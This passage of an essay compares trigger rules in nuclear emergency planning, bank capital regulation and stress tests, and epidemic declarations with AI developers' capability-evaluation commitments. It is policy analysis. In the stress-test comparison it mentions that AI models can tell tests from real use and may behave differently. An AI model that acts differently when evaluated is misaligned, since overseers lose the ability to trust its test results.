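Sometimes the trigger itself is unworkable. The sixth revision, dated November 2012, included an Alert based on analysis of a liquid waste sample. Staff would probably have had to take samples in the field and bring them to a laboratory, which could take several hours. NEI removed the trigger almost twelve years later, in 2024, because no one could do the sampling and analysis within 15 minutes. It blamed insufficient vetting.

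Declaring an emergency too readily can also kill people, because moving the old and the sick is dangerous. In 2020 Thomas McKenna petitioned the NRC to ensure that protective measures in a General Emergency would do more good than harm. He estimated that displacing people after such a declaration could cause 12 times as many deaths as the radiation in a representative accident. Where officials moved people on the basis of projected doses, he estimated 24 to 600 deaths for each one prevented.

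The NRC responded in *Public Protective Actions During a General Emergency* (2025). It did not endorse his figures, since such deaths are hard to estimate precisely, and it rejected his claim that its guidance leads to excessive evacuations. Its earlier studies had found that evacuations save lives, but they had not examined the effects of prolonged displacement. A 2021 NRC study did, and it supported the claim that such displacement may kill more people than radiation, especially among the elderly. The NRC agreed to consider the issue in its rulemaking. Opponents of the petition feared that it would weaken protection and reduce the industry's liability.

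The same document explains the origin of another time limit, the requirement that a plant be able to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. The NRC took that figure from accident scenarios in a 1975 study, which assumed that a release could begin as little as 30 minutes after the accident started. A crew that used the full 15 minutes to classify the event and another 15 to notify would finish as such a release began. More recent studies suggest that crews would have more time before a release.

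### Revision 7 and the rules in 2026

NEI finished the seventh revision in September 2024, and the NRC endorsed it a year later in its *Regulatory Guide* (2025). Plants generally do not have to adopt it. Several changes raise the threshold for declaring an emergency. For example, NEI deleted the Unusual Event trigger for a release at twice the permitted limit for an hour, because the plant's ordinary staff can handle it. It also moved one radiation trigger from Alert down to Unusual Event, but kept the fuel-pool triggers. Some details are still unsettled. In June 2026 NEI asked the NRC how a trigger for failing to shut down the reactor should apply to boiling water reactors, according to the NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Frequently Asked Question* (2026).

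The rules behind the scheme are changing faster. An executive order of May 2025 gave the NRC 18 months to overhaul its regulations, with a deadline of November 23, 2026 (Nuclear News, 2026, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*). On July 1, the NRC (2026) proposed to let every type of reactor use performance-based emergency planning, in which a plant demonstrates in drills and exercises that it can respond effectively. Planning zones would be sized to each plant. The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Rulemaking* had already opened this approach to small modular reactors and some other new designs. In the proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the NRC also says it wants to remove prescriptive language "of lesser safety significance". At the end of October the changes to emergency planning were still a proposal. The first major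 reactor rule to become final under the order covers the use of government test data in license applications (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*).

### Beside an AI commitment

Reactor operators monitor physical quantities, mostly with instruments the plant needs anyway. Engineers know the route radioactive material would take to escape and can place a gauge at each stage. AI developers have no comparable account of how a dangerous capability arises inside a model or how it would lead to harm.

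The protections also combine differently. A reactor's barriers sit one behind another, so the loss of one is a warning while the others still hold. An attacker needs to defeat only one of Karnofsky's two safeguards, reliable refusals and secure weights, which leaves little room for graded steps like those from Alert to General Emergency.

Reactor thresholds are based on dose guidelines, accident analyses and operating experience, but they still apply only to the designs they were written for. NEI publishes separate guidance for reactors with passive safety systems, and it excludes small modular reactors from NEI 99-01 because accidents in them would develop more slowly. Anthropic's placeholder tasks for autonomy, by contrast, had to work for models that nobody had built yet.

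Nuclear plants and AI companies are partly alike in who measures and who decides. At a nuclear plant the shift manager, a company employee, reads the instruments and declares the emergency, and can declare one on judgment alone if no written trigger fits. But the NRC reviews the scheme beforehand and can inspect the response afterward. The plant also only recommends protective measures, and the governor or another public official decides on them. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, no public official had a part in the decision.

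The response to a declared emergency also differs from the one in an AI commitment, since it mobilizes people but doesn't require the plant to stop running. The closer nuclear parallel to a pause is in a plant's technical specifications, the operating limits in its license. If a required safety system, such as a backup generator, is out of service, the operators must restore it within a fixed time, often 72 hours, or shut the reactor down. This rule is very nearly an if-then commitment, has the force of law, and long predates 2023. The difference is that its condition is the state of a safeguard, so nobody needs to test whether a running reactor is dangerous.

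The nuclear lead times are short but based on an analysis, although the 30-minute assumption now looks too pessimistic. Anthropic published no such analysis for its sixfold buffer.

The barrier rule offers one precedent for the AI companies' decisions in 2025 to add safeguards without proof of danger. A crew that has lost two barriers declares a General Emergency without waiting for proof that containment has failed, because it can't rely on containment holding. However, the crew has confirmed that two barriers failed, while the companies had only test results that were hard to interpret.

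Nuclear regulators learned some of what plants should measure from accidents. After Three Mile Island, they required direct indication of valve position and instruments to show whether the core was covered with water. After Fukushima, they required reliable fuel-pool gauges. The AI commitments of 2023 were an attempt to choose what to measure before an accident happened.

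## Banks: capital triggers and stress tests

American bank regulators must intervene when a bank's capital falls below fixed levels. Congress created this system, known as prompt corrective action, in 1991. Capital is roughly what a bank's owners would have left if it sold everything and paid its debts, and it absorbs losses before depositors and their insurer do. The triggers are largely mechanical, and auditors have been able to judge them by several hundred cases from the financial crisis that began in 2007, while nuclear emergency planners have had only a handful of cases.

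### Why Congress limited discretion

During the 1980s, hundreds of savings and loan associations, which took deposits and mostly made home loans, became insolvent. Regulators let many stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the delay often increased the final cost. Because the government insured the deposits, customers had little reason to leave, and the owners could gamble on riskier loans knowing that the insurer would bear most of the losses.

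Congress passed the 1991 law in response to criticism that the regulators had not acted quickly or forcefully enough, according to *Bank Regulation* (2011), an evaluation by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The law removed much of the regulators' discretion to delay but still let them act early.

It sorts banks into five categories. These were the thresholds in 2011:

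| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Leverage | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Under 8% | Under 4% | Under 4% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital, and its growth is limited |
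| Significantly undercapitalized | Under 6% | Under 3% | Under 3% | Regulators must also take stronger steps, such as forcing a sale of shares or a change of managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | – | – | – | Regulators generally must close the bank within 90 days |

A bank falls into the last category if its tangible equity, roughly what shareholders have put in or left in the bank, is 2 percent of its assets or less. The other categories instead use three tests, and a bank must pass all of them to stay in the top two.

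Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' equity, and total capital adds weaker forms such as some long-term debt. The first two ratios divide capital by risk-weighted assets, in which Treasury bonds count at zero, most mortgages at half their value and most corporate loans at full value. The leverage ratio divides Tier 1 capital by all assets, unweighted.

GAO gives the example of a fast-growing bank with 9 percent total capital, 6 percent Tier 1 capital and 3.5 percent leverage capital. Its total capital is adequate and its Tier 1 ratio is at the well-capitalized level, but the bank is undercapitalized because its leverage ratio is below 4 percent. If it had $100 million in assets, it would have $3.5 million of Tier 1 capital and only about $58 million of risk-weighted assets, because many of its assets count as low-risk. It could reach 4 percent by raising another $500,000 of Tier 1 capital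 or by shrinking to $87.5 million in assets. Its growth matters because in 2011 a bank with the best supervisory rating and no significant growth needed only a 3 percent leverage ratio.

Since 2015 regulators have required more Tier 1 capital, with thresholds of 8 percent for a well-capitalized bank and 6 percent for an adequately capitalized one. They also added a ratio for common equity Tier 1 (CET1), the strongest form of capital, with thresholds of 6.5 and 4.5 percent. They dropped the 3 percent exception but left the total capital and leverage thresholds unchanged. The minimums the Federal Reserve (2026) lists for large banks match the current thresholds for adequate capital. GAO's bank would still be undercapitalized today, and its 6 percent Tier 1 ratio would be only just adequate.

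### What happened to 569 banks

Prompt corrective action is meant to make regulators close a failing bank while it still has some capital, so that the insurance fund loses little or nothing. GAO checked this against regulators' records from January 2006 to September 2010. In that period, 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest capital categories. Of these, 270 failed, and every one of those failures cost the fund money. Another 25 banks failed without entering the process.

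Of the 299 banks that survived, 223 were still undercapitalized or on the regulators' list of problem banks at the end of the period, 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the fund, and only 30 were open and out of trouble.

The process made little difference to losses. Failed banks that had been through it had a median loss of 27.7 percent of assets, compared with 29.1 percent for those that had not. After GAO adjusted for the banks' condition before failure, losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower with the process, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

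Regulators told GAO that Congress had not designed the process for such a sharp downturn. Nearly half of the banks that failed had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less, which left little time for a plan to restore capital. Regulators also described benefits that GAO's comparison can't capture. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, said banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, and a bank that does so never appears among the 569. The 90-day deadline also helped state regulators close banks when they were under pressure to wait, and gave buyers time to examine a failing bank, which led to higher bids.

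### Why capital falls late

Capital is a lagging indicator because a bank's losses take time to reach it. A borrower first misses payments. The bank then classes the loan as nonperforming, sets money aside for the expected loss and reports lower earnings. Its capital shrinks only when the losses exceed its earnings. Regulators also rely heavily on figures that banks report each quarter, and a struggling bank has an incentive to be optimistic about its loans.

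GAO tested several earlier signs by building a statistical model of bank failure from ratios researchers had identified in the 1990s. Nonperforming loans were a strong predictor. At the end of 2007, before most of the failures, they made up 3.2 percent of assets at banks that later failed and 1 percent at healthy banks. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised a bank's chance of failing within a year from about 2.8 percent to 7.8 percent. Banks that had concentrated their lending in a few sectors were also more likely to fail, and banks with more securities they could sell quickly were less likely to. These signs gave one to two years' warning. In early 2008, the model's average estimated chance of failure within a year was about 20 percent for banks that would fail without entering the process and about 3 percent for healthy banks.

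Even so, regulators who intervened in every bank with a 20 percent chance of failing within a year would intervene in about four that survived the year for each one that failed. GAO recognized this trade-off and did not propose a particular threshold.

Supervisors already had much of this information. Under the CAMELS system, they rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and they also keep watch lists. Of the 252 failed banks GAO reviewed, 82.5 percent had been on a watch list within two years of failing, typically for well over a year. But of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had received no enforcement action outside prompt corrective action until their last 180 days. Supervisors had time to act earlier, but no rule required them to. GAO recommended that regulators consider triggers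 based on measures other than capital, and the regulators generally agreed.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Twelve years later, no such trigger was in force. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) held deposits for technology companies, mostly above the $250,000 that the government insures, and had put much of the money into long-term bonds. Those bonds lost value when interest rates rose in 2022, but accounting rules let banks leave most such losses out of their capital until they sell the bonds. SVB and Signature Bank both had strong capital measures in 2022, according to GAO's *After 2023 Bank Failures—Here’s Our Roadmap for Improving Bank Oversight* (2025). In March 2023, SVB sold bonds at a loss and said it needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew about $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after. Signature failed the same weekend.

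GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) estimates that the two failures may cost the insurance fund $22.5 billion. SVB's assets grew by 198 percent between 2019 and 2021, compared with a median of 33 percent at 19 similar banks, and regulators had identified concerns as early as 2018. The Federal Reserve, SVB's supervisor, did not begin an enforcement action until August 2022 and had issued none when the bank failed. Its procedures often gave examiners no measurable criteria for escalating a concern.

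GAO took its proposal for noncapital triggers to Congress, suggesting measures of interest rate risk, asset concentration and poor management. As of February 2026 Congress had not acted. In August the Federal Reserve was still reviewing its own escalation procedures. It had also never finished an early intervention rule that a 2010 law required to be in effect by January 2012, according to another 2024 GAO report, *Bank Supervision*.

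### A higher bar for criticism

Regulators have since made it harder for examiners to act on early signs. In August 2026 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a joint rule on when examiners may formally criticize a bank. Under OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a practice counts as unsafe or unsound, a common ground for enforcement, only if it departs from prudent standards. It must also either have already done material harm to the bank's finances, or be likely to do such harm or to pose a material risk of loss to the insurance fund.

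The standard is lower for a "matter requiring attention", a formal notice that the bank must fix something. Examiners can issue one only if they can reasonably expect material harm or find an actual violation of banking law. Anything less is an observation, which the bank doesn't have to act on. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects most findings to become observations (*OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"*, 2026). The rule took effect on November 2. The Federal Reserve did not join it but has adopted similar standards as guidance, which is easier to reverse than a rule.

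The FDIC began changing its practice before the rule was final. In a December memo, it told examiners to rewrite or close existing findings that did not fit the new focus, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDIC Tells Staff to Narrow Bank Examinations Ahead of Final Rule*.

Some opponents argued that a bank's policies and procedures can be leading indicators of financial trouble. The agencies replied that nobody had demonstrated the link and that it did not match their experience as supervisors. They also cited SVB, arguing that the 2023 failures came from material financial weaknesses and that examiners should concentrate on those. GAO, however, had blamed SVB's weak risk management as well as its finances.

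Under the agencies' standard, examiners consider harm to liquidity, earnings, asset quality and exposure to market risk as well as capital. An examiner could still have criticized SVB in 2021 for its uninsured deposits or its bonds. But the bank was growing fast and its capital looked strong, and the examiner would have had to show that material harm could reasonably be expected.

A proposal to revise the CAMELS ratings uses the same idea. Banks, credit unions and supervisors all objected that "material financial risk" is legally ambiguous, according to Campbell (2026), *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire*. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop the higher bar, partly because of risks from AI, as reported in Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

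### Credit Suisse's bonds

Some banks, mainly outside the United States, also have capital triggers in their contracts with investors. A contingent convertible bond pays interest like other bonds, but if the bank's CET1 ratio falls below a stated level, often 5.125 or 7 percent, the bond either turns into shares or loses its value. This reduces the bank's debt when it needs relief, without using public money. Most of these contracts add a discretionary trigger, which lets the regulator order the same thing if it judges that the bank can't survive on its own. The economist Mark Flannery, who proposed such bonds in 2002, wanted to tie the trigger to the bank's share price, which reacts much faster than its accounts.

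At the end of 2022 Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, reported a CET1 ratio of 14.1 percent, twice the higher of the usual triggers. Customers had withdrawn more than 100 billion francs in the previous three months, and the run resumed in March 2023. On March 19 the Swiss government arranged for UBS, a rival bank, to buy Credit Suisse, with state-backed emergency loans. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to write off about 16 billion francs of these bonds, reasoning that the contracts allowed a write-off if the bank needed extraordinary government support. Shareholders, who would normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything, received UBS shares worth about 3 billion francs.

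The capital trigger never fired, but investors challenged the use of the discretionary one. In October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled that the write-off had been unlawful because the contractual condition had not been met. It found that Credit Suisse had enough capital and that the emergency loans were there to provide cash. FINMA said it would appeal. Even with an agreed contract, the parties were still disputing whether the trigger had been met more than two years after the write-off.

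### Stress tests

The supervisory stress test is an anticipatory trigger because it sets a requirement based on losses that have not happened. Each year the Federal Reserve designs a severe hypothetical recession and uses its own models to project how large banks would fare over a little more than two years. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises to 10 percent, and prices fall by 30 percent for houses, 39 percent for commercial property and 58 percent for shares.

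The Federal Reserve then turns the result into a capital requirement. Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) gives the formula for the stress capital buffer:

buffer = the larger of (a) the biggest projected fall in the CET1 ratio plus four quarters of dividends, and (b) 2.5 percent

A bank must hold its stress capital buffer on top of the 4.5 percent minimum, and the eight banks classed as globally systemically important have a further surcharge. If the test projects that a bank's capital ratio would fall from 12 to 9 percent, and its dividends equal 0.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 3 plus 0.5, or 3.5 percent, and its requirement before any surcharge is 8 percent. If the ratio fell by only one point, the formula would give 1.5 percent, so the 2.5 percent floor would apply and the requirement would be 7 percent.

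A poor stress test result raises a bank's capital requirement, but the Federal Reserve still monitors the bank's actual capital afterward. American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* explains that a bank whose capital falls below the requirement faces limits on shareholder payouts and executive bonuses. The test can therefore trigger these limits earlier, but capital itself is no quicker to reflect a bank's problems.

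In the 2026 stress test, the 32 banks tested would have lost nearly $708 billion, and their combined CET1 ratio would have fallen from 12.8 to 11.2 percent, the smallest fall since the buffer began in 2020. The result did not change any bank's requirement, because the Federal Reserve had voted in February to keep existing buffers until 2027, when it could use models that had been through public comment.

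The Federal Reserve proposed changes to its stress test in 2025, after banking groups sued for more say in it. Its board adopted the changes by 6 votes to 1 on September 30, 2026, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). The Federal Reserve will now seek public comment every year on its scenarios and on major changes to its models. From 2028, it will base each bank's capital buffer on the average of the bank's last two test results.

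The Federal Reserve expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Michael Barr, the one dissenter, warned that the changes would weaken the test and the banks' resilience, according to 鲍's Chinese-language news report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, would stop using the test to set capital requirements and have supervisors use it more flexibly to find weaknesses and press banks to fix them.

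The Levy Economics Institute argues that the stress test scenario is the larger problem. The Federal Reserve assumes that interest rates fall in a recession, so it never tests banks against a recession in which rates stay high. High rates appear to help banks because they raise projected income, while many of the losses on bonds stay out of the capital ratios. SVB had grown so fast that it had not yet faced a stress test, but a scenario with falling rates would probably have missed its main weakness.

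Averaging would then slow the response once the test started to pick up a growing risk. If a bank's projected fall rose from 2 points one year to 4 the next, with dividends of 0.5 points, its buffer would be 4.5 percent under the old method but 3.5 percent with averaging. It would reach 4.5 percent a year later if the projected fall stayed at 4 points.

### Compared with capability evaluations

Bank regulators use a hypothetical recession much as AI commitments use capability evaluations. The Federal Reserve's projection of how a bank would fare in that recession determines how much capital the bank needs, and under Anthropic's 2023 policy, test results determined which safeguards a model needed. Both obligations apply before any harm occurs. The Federal Reserve had been setting requirements this way for years before any AI company did.

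The Federal Reserve tests whether a bank could survive an outside shock, while AI testers look for harm that a model could help cause to others. The Federal Reserve's task is also easier because it starts with a list of loans and securities and has records of how similar ones fared in past recessions. AI testers have no past catastrophes to calibrate against, and a low score is weak evidence of safety.

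Bank stress tests and AI evaluations are both less useful if the subject can prepare for them. The Federal Reserve long withheld details of its models, partly so that banks would not tailor their portfolios to them, and regular public comment will make this easier. A mortgage performs the same whether or not it is being tested, but AI models can increasingly tell tests from real use and may behave differently. Both kinds of test can also miss risks their designers did not think to include, as happened when the Federal Reserve's stress scenarios assumed falling interest rates.

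Bank stress tests and AI commitments also differ in who runs the test. The Federal Reserve uses its own models on data that banks must supply, and it sets the capital requirement itself. In 2023 the AI companies mostly tested their own models and judged the results themselves.

The formula also makes the response gradual, because a bank above the floor must hold slightly more capital if its result is slightly worse. Anthropic's threshold for autonomy was all or nothing. A graded response needs a safeguard that can be added in small amounts, as capital can, and protection against theft or jailbreaks is much harder to increase that way.

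## Epidemics: emergency declarations, pandemic phases and virus risk scores

The main trigger regime for epidemics is the International Health Regulations (2005), which bind nearly every country. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, administers them. By the end of the twentieth century, the previous version covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. After SARS, a new respiratory disease, spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003, governments rewrote the rules to cover any outbreak or other health event that might cross borders.

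The new Regulations took effect in 2007 and contain two triggers. A government decides whether it must report an event to WHO, and WHO's director-general decides whether the event is an international emergency.

### Four questions

When a health ministry learns of a worrying event, it works through a flowchart, the *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*, which asks four questions:

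- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. It must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new subtype of human influenza without asking the questions. For Ebola, cholera and several other diseases, it must always ask them. Amendments adopted in 2024, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), add clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause to this second group. COVID-19 was first noticed in Wuhan as a cluster of that kind.

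The ministry can count the answers mechanically, but it has to use judgment to reach each one because no numerical threshold defines "serious" or "significant". It also has a reason to answer no, since other countries may react to a report by closing borders or refusing goods. The Regulations partly correct for this by letting WHO follow up reports from other sources and ask the government to verify them. If the government turns down WHO's offer of help and the risk is large enough, WHO "should" share what it knows with other countries ("may" before the 2024 amendments).

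### Declaring an international emergency

The director-general decides whether a notified event is a "public health emergency of international concern", defined as an extraordinary event that poses a risk to other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. He consults the affected country and an emergency committee of outside experts, but neither can veto the decision. In July 2022 the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared mpox an emergency although the committee had not reached agreement.

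Once the WHO Director-General declares an emergency, he must issue temporary recommendations on matters such as screening travelers. They lapse after three months unless he extends them. The International Health Regulations define them as "non-binding advice", so countries' response to an emergency is largely voluntary, although their duty to report is binding.

The emergency committee for COVID-19 met on January 22 and 23, 2020, and split over whether the outbreak was an emergency. Tedros declared one on January 30, when there were fewer than 100 confirmed cases outside China. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the episode for WHO's members, concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the definition by the committee's first meeting. It also criticized governments, most of which waited through February to see what would happen. A declaration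 eight days earlier might not have changed much if they had waited anyway.

On March 11 Tedros called COVID-19 a pandemic. Many governments acted only then, though the word had no legal meaning in the Regulations.

### The pandemic emergency

The 2024 amendments give it one. A "pandemic emergency" is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

- it has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so
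- it is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so
- it needs rapid and fair international action involving the whole of government and society

All four conditions must hold, but the words "at high risk" let WHO act on a forecast. The amendments took effect for most countries on September 19, 2025, according to WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). The date was a year later for four countries that had rejected an earlier set of changes. The United States rejected the amendments.

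The higher level adds very little to the response, because most of the amended duties, such as WHO's duty to help countries get vaccines and medicines, apply to any international emergency. A separate Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in 2025, would attach more duties to the higher level once it is in force, such as requiring participating manufacturers to give WHO access to a share of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce during a pandemic emergency.

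WHO applied the new definition to an Ebola outbreak in May 2026. Tedros declared an international emergency but judged that the outbreak did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency. Laboratories had confirmed eight cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where officials were also investigating 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Uganda had confirmed two cases in travelers with no apparent link to each other. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, and at least four health workers had died. In *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), WHO inferred that the outbreak was probably much larger than reported.

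He did so before the emergency committee had met. The committee met two days later and agreed on both points (WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). This was much faster than in 2020, but it did not contain the outbreak. By late August Uganda had gone more than a month without a new case, while the committee considered the epidemic's growth in the Congo "of grave concern" (WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). By November 24 the Congo had reported over 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths (Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research*, 2026). Armed conflict kept responders away from patients, and in May there was no approved vaccine or treatment for this species of the virus. The same declaration covered both countries, so their outcomes probably differed more because of what each was able to do in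 response.

An emergency can also last more than a decade. The polio emergency has been in force since May 2014, and WHO extended its temporary recommendations again after a committee meeting in May 2026, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*. The Regulations bar temporary recommendations from continuing past the second annual World Health Assembly after a declaration.

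### The numbered phases

For influenza, WHO also used to run a scale of numbered pandemic phases. It revised the scale several times, and the version it published in April 2009 had six:

| Phase | What had to be true |
|---|---|
| 1 | No flu virus circulating in animals is known to have infected people |
| 2 | A flu virus circulating in animals has infected people |
| 3 | An animal or part-animal virus causes scattered cases or small clusters in people but can't sustain outbreaks in a community |
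| 4 | The virus spreads between people well enough to sustain community outbreaks |
| 5 | Sustained community outbreaks occur in at least two countries in one WHO region |
| 6 | Sustained community outbreaks also occur in a country in another region |

WHO recommended actions for governments at each phase. Phases 1 to 3 were anticipatory, since they could apply before any outbreak among people. Beyond phase 3, the phase depended only on the virus's spread between people, and then between countries and regions.

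That same month a new H1N1 virus appeared in Mexico and the United States. WHO moved to phase 4 on April 27 and to phase 5 two days later. On June 11, with nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries and 144 deaths, it declared phase 6. Margaret Chan, then the director-general, described the pandemic as moderate, but the scale did not measure severity.

Several European governments had signed advance vaccine contracts that took effect at phase 6. France ordered 94 million doses but vaccinated fewer than 6 million people. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused WHO of causing unjustified alarm and wasting public money. The *British Medical Journal* reported that some experts who had advised WHO on influenza had financial ties to drug companies. Critics also noted that WHO had removed a reference to "enormous numbers of deaths" from a description of pandemics on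 its website.

WHO then commissioned a review, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, a former dean of Harvard's public health school. His committee found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decisions, and noted that severity had never been part of the formal phase definitions. But it criticized WHO for lacking a consistent way to assess severity and called the phases needlessly complex.

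The case for leaving severity out is that officials can't measure it early. At first they see mainly the patients who reach a hospital, which can make a virus look more severe than it is, and severity differs between countries and age groups. A flu vaccine takes about six months to produce, so a government that waits for good data on deaths may get its doses after the main wave. Death counts can also be far too low. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths from H1N1, but researchers led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) later estimated about 284,000 in the first year, with wide uncertainty.

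These arguments justify starting vaccine production on evidence of spread, but not committing every country to the same purchase because of one global number. In 2013 WHO replaced the six phases with four broad ones (interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition). Each government would assess its own risk and decide what to do, while WHO used the phases to describe the global situation. WHO also developed a separate assessment of how transmissible and severe an influenza epidemic is. The new system avoids unnecessary vaccine orders in a mild pandemic, but no government has promised to act at any particular point in a severe one.

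### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank tried a much more mechanical trigger. Its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, announced in 2016 and opened in 2017, was meant to get money to poor countries quickly once an outbreak became serious. The Bank designed it with the West African Ebola epidemic in mind. It said that such a facility could have released $100 million by July 2014, three months before money on that scale began to flow, by which time cases had increased tenfold.

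The facility included insurance worth up to $425 million. The Bank sold $320 million of bonds and arranged another $105 million through swaps, contracts in which investors take on a risk in return for regular payments. If an outbreak met the conditions, the bondholders would lose some or all of their money, which the Bank would give to affected countries. In return, they received interest of 6.5 or 11.1 percentage points above the standard bank lending rate, depending on the risk. The extra interest on the bonds came to about $25 million a year, which donors including Japan and Germany helped to pay.

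For a coronavirus, the main conditions were:

- at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began
- at least 250 people had died in countries eligible for World Bank loans, which include China
- at least 20 of the deaths were in a second such country
- the number of cases was still growing, by a statistical test

Payments increased with the number of deaths. For the family of viruses that includes Ebola, the insurance would pay $45 million at 250 deaths, $90 million at 750 and $150 million at 2,500. The maximum payment for a coronavirus was about $196 million.

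COVID-19 met the conditions on deaths and countries by the end of February 2020, when China had more than 2,500 deaths and Iran had more than 20. The waiting period ran until about March 24, by which time WHO had counted more than 16,000 deaths. The growth condition took longer to meet. On April 17, AIR Worldwide, the outside firm that did the calculations, reported that every condition had been met. By then, the world had more than 2 million confirmed cases. The Bank allocated $195.84 million, the full amount for a coronavirus, to 64 of the poorest countries.

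By then the Bank had been offering ordinary emergency finance for over a month. On March 3 it had announced up to $12 billion for the response to COVID-19, without needing a trigger. The facility's insurance paid nothing for an Ebola epidemic that killed nearly 2,300 people in the Congo between 2018 and 2020, because no second country reached 20 deaths. Olga Jonas, an economist who had worked on pandemic risk at the Bank, argued in *Nature* in 2019 that the design would pay too late to stop an outbreak and that the money would do more good if governments spent it on preparedness.

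The World Bank replied that the insurance was for rare, severe outbreaks in several countries. A separate cash fund covered smaller outbreaks and gave about $61 million to the Ebola response in the Congo. Because the insurance had fixed conditions, the Bank didn't have to appeal to donors during a crisis or argue with investors about whether to pay. The countries never had to repay the money. No one had to go to court over the result in 2020, as Credit Suisse's bondholders did over a trigger that depended on a regulator's judgment.

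The defense is fair, but it doesn't answer the complaint about timing. Investors can only price a risk that they can model, and the conditions that made this risk easy to model also made payment slow. Confirmed deaths are a lagging indicator, as capital is for a bank, because patients die weeks after infection and laboratories confirm the cause even later. Two further conditions delayed payment while the virus spread. A facility that paid at the first signs of an outbreak would have paid more often, and donors would have had to offer investors more interest.

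The Bank dropped plans for a second version, and the facility closed in 2021. The Pandemic Fund, which the Bank has hosted since 2022, gives countries grants to prepare for outbreaks and has no comparable payout trigger.

### Scoring viruses before they spread

Influenza specialists can also assess a virus before it causes a pandemic. The CDC's Influenza Risk Assessment Tool, which it developed with outside experts after the 2009 pandemic, scores flu viruses that circulate in animals and don't yet spread easily among people. In 2016, WHO published a similar tool, the Tool for Influenza Pandemic Risk Assessment, in which experts also rate their confidence in their scores.

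The CDC's tool answers two questions. One is how likely the virus is to gain the ability to spread steadily from person to person. The other is how much harm it would do if it did. Experts score the virus from 1 to 10 on ten criteria, in three groups:

- the virus itself: its genetic makeup, how well it attaches to cells in the human airway, whether it spreads between laboratory animals, and whether antiviral drugs work against it
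- the human population: how many people have some immunity, how severe the disease is, and how well existing vaccine candidates match the virus
- its ecology: how widespread it is in animals, which species it infects, and how often it has infected people

The CDC ranks the criteria by importance, separately for each question, and turns each rank into a weight. The top criterion gets about 29 percent of the total weight and the last gets 1 percent. Raising the experts' score on the top criterion from 3 to 7 would add about 1.2 points to the overall score, while the same change on the last criterion would add 0.04. A final score below 4 means low risk, 4 to just under 8 means moderate risk, and 8 or more means high risk.

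In 2024 the CDC assessed an H5N1 bird flu virus taken from a dairy worker in Texas. It scored 5.79 for emergence and 6.12 for impact, both moderate. A 1996 duck virus that the CDC includes as a low-risk example scored 2.3 and 2.4, and the highest-scoring virus, a 2017 H7N9 strain, scored 6.5 and 7.5.

The CDC uses the tool's scores to decide which viruses to address first, for example by preparing a vaccine strain, testing a vaccine in people or adding doses to the national stockpile. No score requires any of these steps, and the CDC says the tool does not predict pandemics. In May 2025 the US health department canceled its contract with Moderna to develop a bird flu vaccine, while the CDC still gave a moderate risk rating to the H5N1 viruses it had assessed.

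### Testing a virus and testing a model

These scores resemble capability evaluations more than the Federal Reserve's stress test does, because both assess the harm something could do to others. They also face the problem Karnofsky described for AI. Researchers can't ethically infect people to find out whether an animal virus spreads between them, so they use ferrets, which catch and pass on flu in much the way people do. Experts disagree about how far the ferret results apply to people, as they do about how far novices' results on harmless laboratory tasks apply to dangerous ones.

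But the ferret result is only one of ten criteria. Several others, especially the number of people already infected, reflect past events, so the score is partly anticipatory and partly a response to an existing hazard.

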